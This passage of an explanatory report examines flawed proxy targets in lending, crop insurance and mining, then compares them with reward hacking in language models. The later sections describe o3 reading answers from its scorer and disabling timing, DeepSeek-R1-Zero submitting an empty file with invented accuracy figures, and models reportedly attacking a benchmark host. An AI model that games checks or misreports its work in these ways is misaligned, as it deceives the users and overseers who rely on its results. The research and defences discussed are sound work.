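The cheapest test needs little new data. Staff write down the aim and the exact definition of the label, then look for cases in which the two would come apart. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take a set of questions for this from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as social status. They call the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture its construct validity. Several of their questions suit a lender that labels a loan "good" if the borrower never falls three months behind in the first year:

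| Question | What the lender could check |
|---|---|
| Does the measure stay the same when nothing real has changed? | Whether starting the year a few weeks later relabels many borrowers |
| Does it leave out part of the aim? | Whether it ignores repeat borrowing and the cost of collection |
| Does it pick up something else? | Whether "good" borrowers are mostly those whose branch granted payment holidays |
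| Does it agree with a measure already known to be sound? | Whether older "good" loans also led to long-run profit |

A check for a wrong target can be very simple. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's income over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have found the problem by measuring the same person's income from different starting dates.

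Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Models that predict reoffending from arrests tend to agree with one another, but all of them miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Satellite yield estimates that match falsified crop-cutting records have the same weakness.

A review like this takes a few days or weeks of staff time, but it depends on what the reviewers know. Reviewers in Malawi could have asked which type of maize farmers grew, but they would have needed a survey to find out. The review also has no pass mark, since Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree.

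For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose targets. The data scientists weighed validity against simplicity, ease of prediction, use in other settings and available resources. Some switched targets when the first proved too hard to predict, much as the CarCorp team replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores. Such a switch can make a model more accurate while moving it further from the aim, so a reviewer should ask for a record of each change and the reason for it.

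### Comparing decisions with another outcome

If a target captures everything the operator wants, people with the same score should do about equally well on other measures of the operator's aim. To test this, an operator can pick an outcome that it did not use in training and compare it among past cases with similar scores. Suppose a lender finds that, among borrowers with a predicted default risk of about 10%, shopkeepers earned it £200 each over two years while salaried workers earned it £80. Its default forecasts may be right for both groups, but they leave out something that affects its profit.

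The best-known use of this test concerned the American health programmes that used future medical costs as a proxy for need. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predicted costs with patients' actual health. Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same predicted costs, because poorer access to care had kept their past costs down. Only 18% of the patients the model selected for extra help were Black. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this, because cost was the faulty proxy.

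The other outcome may also be a poor proxy, especially if it comes from the same records as the label. The main drawback is often the wait for that outcome. A lender can save time by using loans it made three years ago, if its customers and prices have not changed much. Even then, the lender learns nothing about applicants it turned away.

### What does it cost to approve people at random?

To learn about rejected applicants, a lender can approve a small random share of them. Kozodoi and colleagues give a formula for the expected profit on a loan, which can be used to estimate the price of doing so:

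profit = PD × A(1 + i)(1 − LGD) + (1 − PD) × A(1 + i) − A,

where A is the amount lent, i is the interest, PD is the probability of default and LGD is the share of the debt that the lender loses in a default. They assume an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33%, so the borrower owes $440. If the lender recovers half of that after a default, it earns $65 on a repaid loan and loses $155 on a bad one. The expected profit is therefore about $65 − $220 × PD, and the lender breaks even at a default risk of about 30%.

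Suppose the lender rejects 20,000 people a year and approves 400 of them at random. It could draw them from everyone it rejected or only from those just below the cut-off. The default rates here are invented:

| Who can be chosen | Default rate | Loss per loan | Loss on 400 loans | 95% range for the measured default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rejected applicant | 70% | $89 | $35,600 | 65.5% to 74.5% |
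| Only those just below the cut-off | 35% | $12 | $4,800 | 30.3% to 39.7% |

If the lender also makes 10,000 ordinary loans with a default rate of 24%, it earns about $122,000 on them. The wider sample would use up 29% of that profit and the narrower one 4%. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) recommends the narrower approach, in which a lender sets a minimum score for these extra loans and limits how often it makes them. However, the lender then learns nothing about good customers whom its model scores very badly.

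So far the narrower sample has only confirmed that the cut-off is right for a first loan. To test the target, the lender has to keep following the borrowers. If the 260 who repay go on to earn it another $40 each, the total of $10,400 exceeds the $4,800 loss, and the group is worth about $14 a person. In that case the lender should have been approving the group, which means the target was wrong even though the default forecasts were correct.

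A sample of 400 gives only a rough estimate of the default rate in smaller groups. For a group of 40 borrowers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out harm to borrowers. About 280 people in the wider sample would default, and some could find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

A South African lender has run a test like this. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes how the lender, whose loans had an annual rate of 200%, encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly missed its criteria. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the sample was 787 rejected applicants, none of whom a loan officer had judged egregiously uncreditworthy. The researchers later surveyed applicants about their spending and health, and found significant net benefits for borrowers. J-PAL, a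 research centre that runs such trials, reports that the loans were also profitable, though less so than loans to more creditworthy customers. The lender's criteria had therefore been too strict even for its own profit. Borrowers also felt more stressed, although men had fewer symptoms of depression.

Random approvals also help a lender judge its forecasts. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated a system that learned only from the applicants it approved. The study scored the system by how often it ranked a good applicant above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The system appeared to score 0.795, but its true score across all applicants was 0.671. Adding random approvals raised the true score to 0.738. Without them, the system approved nobody from one group making up 15% of applicants, although a system that learned from everyone's outcomes would have approved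 59% of that group.

Farms and mines can use the same idea. A farmer can vary the nitrogen rate on a few strips of a field, and a mine can leave a few randomly chosen pumps running past 5,000 hours if a failure would cost little and endanger nobody. Trials of this kind on a driverless truck's braking rule need an area closed to other traffic.

### Running the old and new systems side by side

An operator can let a new system make recommendations while the old one still makes the decisions, and examine the cases where they differ. This takes little beyond computing and staff time and puts nobody at risk. A mine could feed one shift's data to a dispatcher that maximises tonnes and to another that must keep the processing plant supplied, and count how often they would send the same truck to different places.

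Two systems can agree because they share the same wrong target. A lender would learn more by ranking applicants with two models, one that predicts default and one that predicts long-run profit, and asking experienced staff to review the applicants whom the models rank most differently.

Outcomes are also missing for many of the cases where two systems disagree. Suppose they agree on 9,000 of 10,000 loan applicants. Of the other 1,000, the old system approves 400 and the new one would approve the remaining 600. The lender will find out whether the 400 repay, but it won't find out about the 600 unless it lends to some of them.

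A side-by-side trial can also miss a wrong target if the old process is producing the good results that the new system predicts. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of returning to hospital. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma to intensive care, which lowered their risk. During a side-by-side trial, doctors would continue to do this, so the model's forecasts would look accurate. The harm would begin only when the hospital relied on the model and stopped giving those patients extra care.

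Indian states that combine satellite estimates with crop cutting already have a version of this comparison, which they will lose if crop cutting ends.

### Checking where reports and the proxy disagree

Complaints and field reports can show where to look for a bad target. In Malawi, the gap between the drought model's count and the official estimate prompted an investigation, but only after the harvest had failed. An operator could routinely list the cases in which its system reports no problem but people on the ground do, and send someone to check a random sample of them.

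Suppose farmers in 200 villages report failed harvests where a satellite model finds none. The insurer randomly picks 30 of those villages and 30 where nobody complained, and pays an independent team to weigh the crop from random plots in each. If the model is badly wrong in 12 of the first 30, the complaints deserve attention. If it is also wrong in 3 of the villages without complaints, some farmers are losing money without reporting it. Checking only the complaints would miss those farmers and make the model look less accurate than it is overall.

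The team that weighs the crops has to arrive before farmers clear their fields, so the insurer must plan and pay for the visits in advance. Weighing crops also can't reveal losses unrelated to the harvest, such as the hunger that high food prices caused in Malawi.

### Are there things nobody should predict?

Some researchers think better tests are not enough. Wang and colleagues criticise predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Machine-learning credit scoring fits this definition, but truck dispatch and village yield estimates don't, because they are not about individuals.

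"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and examines eight systems, including Upstart's, for seven flaws. These include a mismatch between target and aim, people gaming the system, and the lack of a real way to contest a decision. The paper reports at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. It argues that engineering can't remove these flaws without losing what makes the approach attractive. For example, experiments could show whether decisions help, but they can take years, and a product that needs them is no longer quick and cheap to install. The paper concludes that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, and it offers 27 questions for developers to answer.

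Alternatives include simpler rules and partial lotteries, in which an institution chooses at random among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery among borderline loan applicants would also give the lender the random sample it needs to test its target.

The opposing case starts by comparing a model with what it would replace. Wang and colleagues themselves set out several of its arguments. Human decisions are inconsistent and can be biased. Johnson and Zhang argue that the rules governments write by hand often have vague goals, use crude categories that interest groups have lobbied for, and never get tested. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a good forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that few social problems are like this. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but the interest rate on a loan affects whether the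 borrower can repay it.

Evidence from the British lender whose examiners earned bonuses for avoiding early defaults gives limited support to the case for models. A model with a good target did better there than people with a bad one, but that is little evidence that a model with the same bad target would also do better.

Presuming that such systems are illegitimate seems too strong for lending. A lender has to choose somehow, and evidence that a model has flaws doesn't show that they are worse than a loan officer's. Wang and colleagues also had only partial or circumstantial evidence on Upstart for six of the seven flaws, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. They accept a lower standard for private firms, and for decisions where people can go elsewhere. Their demand that developers carry the burden of proof is more persuasive, because lenders, not rejected applicants, hold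 the records needed to test a target.

Later work has moved towards testing whole systems. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the introduction of a predictive system as an intervention, not as an isolated prediction task. The test is then whether people fare better with the system than without it, and either the model or the human process could prove better. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, praises their paper for bringing together the problems that arise when developers fixate on accuracy.

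### What do the rules require in late 2026?

Regulators mostly ask whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented. The rules most relevant to lenders and mines differ in how far they go beyond that:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they test the choice of target? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 | No, but developers must document it. The required tests concern accuracy, robustness and bias. |
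| EU rules for AI in machinery | New safety requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | Unknown until the European Commission writes them |
| US guidance on bank models | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable | They encourage it, by comparing results with the bank's objectives |

The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. They must also state what their data are supposed to measure and what the system is designed to optimise. An inspector could start from these statements, but a developer could comply by writing "repayment within twelve months" without showing that this target serves anyone's aim. Lenders must separately assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, which could reveal harm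 to borrowers.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The same amendment lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A European lender could use those data to check whether people with the same score but different backgrounds have equally good outcomes.

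Systems already on the market before the new date can stay in use without meeting the duties unless their design changes significantly. Replacing a bad target could well count as a significant change, so the exemption may give some lenders a reason to keep one.

For machinery, the amendment moves most of the AI requirements from the AI Act to the EU's machinery law. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk body, notes that the stated purpose is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The rules concern safety, so they could cover a driverless truck's braking system but probably not dispatch software that fails to account for the processing plant. Western Australia's mining code already comes closer to testing the aim itself, because it calls for operators to show that a system is safe as well as performing as designed.

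The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, leaves more room to question a target. It advises banks to state a model's purpose clearly at the start, compare the model's output with real outcomes, and judge performance "relative to model objectives and business use". It also recommends that independent experts challenge each important model, and that they have enough standing to force changes. A bank that gave "long-term profitable customers" as its model's purpose would have trouble passing such a review if its only evidence was about early default.

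Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers models that banks buy from other companies, but excludes generative and agentic AI and simple rule-based software. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, so examiners now have only the general principles.

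## How do these failures compare with reward hacking in language models?

Reward hacking occurs when a trained system finds behaviour that scores well on its target but defeats the target's purpose. The software on farms, in mines and at lenders has rarely done this. Most of it applied a bad rule or label much as people had written it. Borrowers, loan officers and officials were usually the ones who looked for ways to get a better score.

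How similar the two problems are depends partly on how reward hacking is defined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, follows Skalse and colleagues, who say reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. A dispatcher that maximised tonnes by sending every truck to the waste would meet this definition. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering work, has a much stricter audit, which counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the work, for example by editing the program that collects the results. None of the farm, mine or lending systems did anything like that.

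In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" more broadly. His examples include image models trained to detect pneumonia that instead learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many cases. Leaf-disease models that recognise the photo session instead of the disease have the same fault.

### From a racing boat to software tests

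OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early example of reward hacking. OpenAI trained an agent by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The company had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

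Language models now do similar things in programming tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The model's program took the correct answer from the scoring software, which had already calculated it, and disabled the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks were also harder. People in the Nairobi phone experiment likewise gamed a rule much more effectively once they could see it.

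Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of what a race was for, o3 seems to have recognised that it was cheating. When METR asked it whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On another task, it planned to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts both with and without a request not to cheat. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the same way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

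Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

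*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or through shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, the DeepSeek model read the program that checked submissions, noticed that the program never opened the required file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Some of the other cases are more debatable because they involved reading files that the instructions did not forbid.

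All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, where the honest solution took more work but the shortcuts were the same. Protecting the scoring files, checking each step and limiting what the models could read cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on how many tasks they solved.

### Five points of comparison

The table compares language-model agents with three of the systems from earlier sections.

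| | Coding agent | Phone lender's score | Satellite crop insurance | Truck dispatcher trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the optimising? | Training, then the agent itself | Model fitting, the lender's cut-off and borrowers | Model fitting and officials who report yields | Training |
| How hard does it search? | Very hard, over long series of commands | Weakly, by sorting the people who apply | Hardly at all, with one estimate per village | Moderately, among a few sites |
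| When does the true outcome appear? | Often within hours, if someone reads the code | Weeks for repayment, years for profit or welfare | At harvest, if someone weighs the crop | Within a shift or two |
| Do people respond to the rule? | Test designers close loopholes | Yes, some borrowers game it | Yes, some officials misreported yields | Very little |
| Who bears the error? | Users and the developer | The lender and its borrowers | Mostly farmers, when estimates are too high | The mine |

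The biggest difference is whether the system can tamper with its own score. The dispatcher could choose where to send a truck, but it could not alter the tonnage count. A coding agent can often open, rewrite or bypass the program that scores it. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. At lenders and in crop insurance, the known tampering was done by people, such as loan officers.

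Fast feedback helps mine operators notice an idle processing plant, but it also means training can reinforce a language model's successful hack long before anyone reads the code. A lender that waits two years for profit figures corrects its mistakes slowly, although its model also gets few chances to learn an exploit.

Some bad targets may stay in use because the people who could change them aren't harmed by the errors, even when a fix would be easy. Developers of language models lose customers when a model's code only appears to work, so they have a commercial reason to stop reward hacking. An insurer, however, saves money when a yield estimate is too high and farmers go unpaid.

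### When does an incomplete target backfire?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising a target that leaves out something valuable can eventually do more harm than good. In the paper's model, a designer cares about several features of the world but gives the system a target that covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the system can keep raising its score on the target only by taking resources from the features it ignores.

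Suppose a mine divides 100 crew hours a week between hauling ore and repairing roads, and the value of the week to the mine is

√(hauling hours) + √(repair hours).

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before. The mine starts with 20 hours of hauling and 80 of repairs, for a value of 13.4. Software that counts only hauling starts moving hours from repairs to hauling. At 50 hours each, the value has risen to 14.1, so the incomplete target has helped. At 80 hours of hauling, the value is back to 13.4, and at 100 it is only 10.

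The theorem covers cases where the loss has no such floor. However low a level of value one picks, optimising the incomplete target will eventually push the world below it, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for any optimisation method, but it requires several assumptions:

- The target never changes.
- Pushing any feature far enough is either impossible or not worth what it costs in other features.
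- At least one omitted feature can become extremely bad.
- The system optimises its target completely.

No system in the earlier sections clearly meets all of these conditions. A dispatcher that maximises tonnes comes close, because it takes trucks away from ore and optimises thoroughly. But ore deliveries can't fall below zero, and managers would change the target once the plant stopped. Fertiliser software that maximises yield leaves out cost and pollution, but it stops adding nitrogen where yield peaks, which limits the damage. A credit cut-off can fail to account for serious harm to borrowers, but it only sorts applicants and doesn't search for ways to extract more repayment. Malawi's drought model did not optimise anything when it calculated a payout.

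Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the features its target omits, much as a minimum ore supply would constrain the dispatcher. The other is to keep updating the target, which works if people can revise it before the system has changed the world too much. A mine can revise its target within a shift, but replacing the false yield records in India's crop insurance takes years.

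A target that covers every feature can still be wrong if it oversimplifies how much each one matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the theorem ignores such targets, and shows that they can be disastrous too.

One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. An agent agrees with people about the value of three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. It values 75% of the settings correctly, but if it optimises fully, it will always choose the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an agent could value 99.9% of them correctly and still choose a crash. The example shows that an agent with a terrible target could pass a strict test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

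### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart effects

As noted earlier, optimising a proxy does more damage when very large gaps between proxy and aim are common. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish three effects, according to what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy gets stricter:

- In a benign effect, the proxy says less and less about which of the top cases is best, but the goal still rises as far as it can.
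- In a weak effect, the goal stays below its maximum however far the proxy rises.
- In a strong effect, the goal falls towards its minimum.

The wheat trial described earlier is an example of a benign effect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when very large gaps are fairly common. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, choosing a top fraction smaller than

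√(1/ρ² − 1)

may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all candidates, and at 0.99 it is 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the gaps are normally distributed, the limits are much looser. Their formula for that case gives about 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and roughly one in 50 billion at 0.99.

A lender that approves the best 60% of its applicants is selecting only mildly by this standard. The gap between score and profit on a small loan is also limited, since the lender can't lose much more than it lent. Most of the credit failures in earlier sections therefore look like missed profit rather than a collapse in profit. Subprime mortgages are an important exception because the loans were large and many defaulted at the same time, so the errors did not average out.

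A training process that keeps the best of a million attempts selects far more strictly. Cheating also produces the worst kind of gap between score and true value, because a program that overwrites its own checker gets a perfect score and does no useful work. The largest errors therefore occur where the true value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong effect has a similar pattern.

Maier and colleagues argue that strong effects are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise such systems. The claim about the breaking point is easier to accept than the claim that strong effects are the default. Majka and El-Mhamdi derived their strong effect from one constructed example, which shows that such effects are possible but not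 that they are normal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail. It also proves that, for any amount of detail, some proxy gives better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Good results from a weak optimiser are therefore little evidence that a stronger one with the same target will also do well.

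### Are these cases evidence about advanced AI?

The cases from farms, mines and lenders are good evidence that organisations can keep a wrong target for years, even when it costs them money. The British lender rewarded its examiners for avoiding early defaults while losing long-run profit. Ohio's extension service recommended nitrogen rates based on yield goals for about three decades. Both used a number that was easy to get, and AI developers are under similar pressure to train models on whatever a program can check.

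*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares misspecified objectives to contracts, which can't cover every situation that might arise. Malawi's drought insurance policy, which specified the wrong variety of maize, was one such contract.

The cases are much weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do with a bad target. Many involved omissions that no system exploited. The trucks at Jimblebar lacked information about wet roads, but they had not learned to slide as a way of improving their score. No software searched for a type of maize that would avoid a payout. Better checklists might have prevented these failures, but they would be less effective against an agent that looks for whatever the checklists missed.

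The loan officer may be a closer parallel to a language-model agent than the credit model is. Loan officers understood what the rating was for, could change its inputs, and did so when their pay depended on volume. But people who understand a rule and have a reason to break it don't always do so. METR's paid testers also stood to gain from cheating and almost never did. Professional norms or the fear of getting caught may explain the difference.

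It is also unclear whether reward hacking becomes more frequent as models improve. Two of the studies Rogero reviews found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found that more capable models cheat less. The methods of cheating have become more sophisticated, so a lower rate would not necessarily mean less harm.

The two problems would occur together if a company gave a capable agent one of the targets described in earlier sections. Suppose a lender counts a loan as bad after three months of arrears and tells an agent with access to its loan system to reduce bad loans. The agent could grant every struggling borrower an extension just before the third month ends. The bad-loan rate would fall to zero without anyone repaying more. Thaman's results suggest that the lender could partly defend against this by denying the agent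 the power to grant extensions and access to the records used to judge it.
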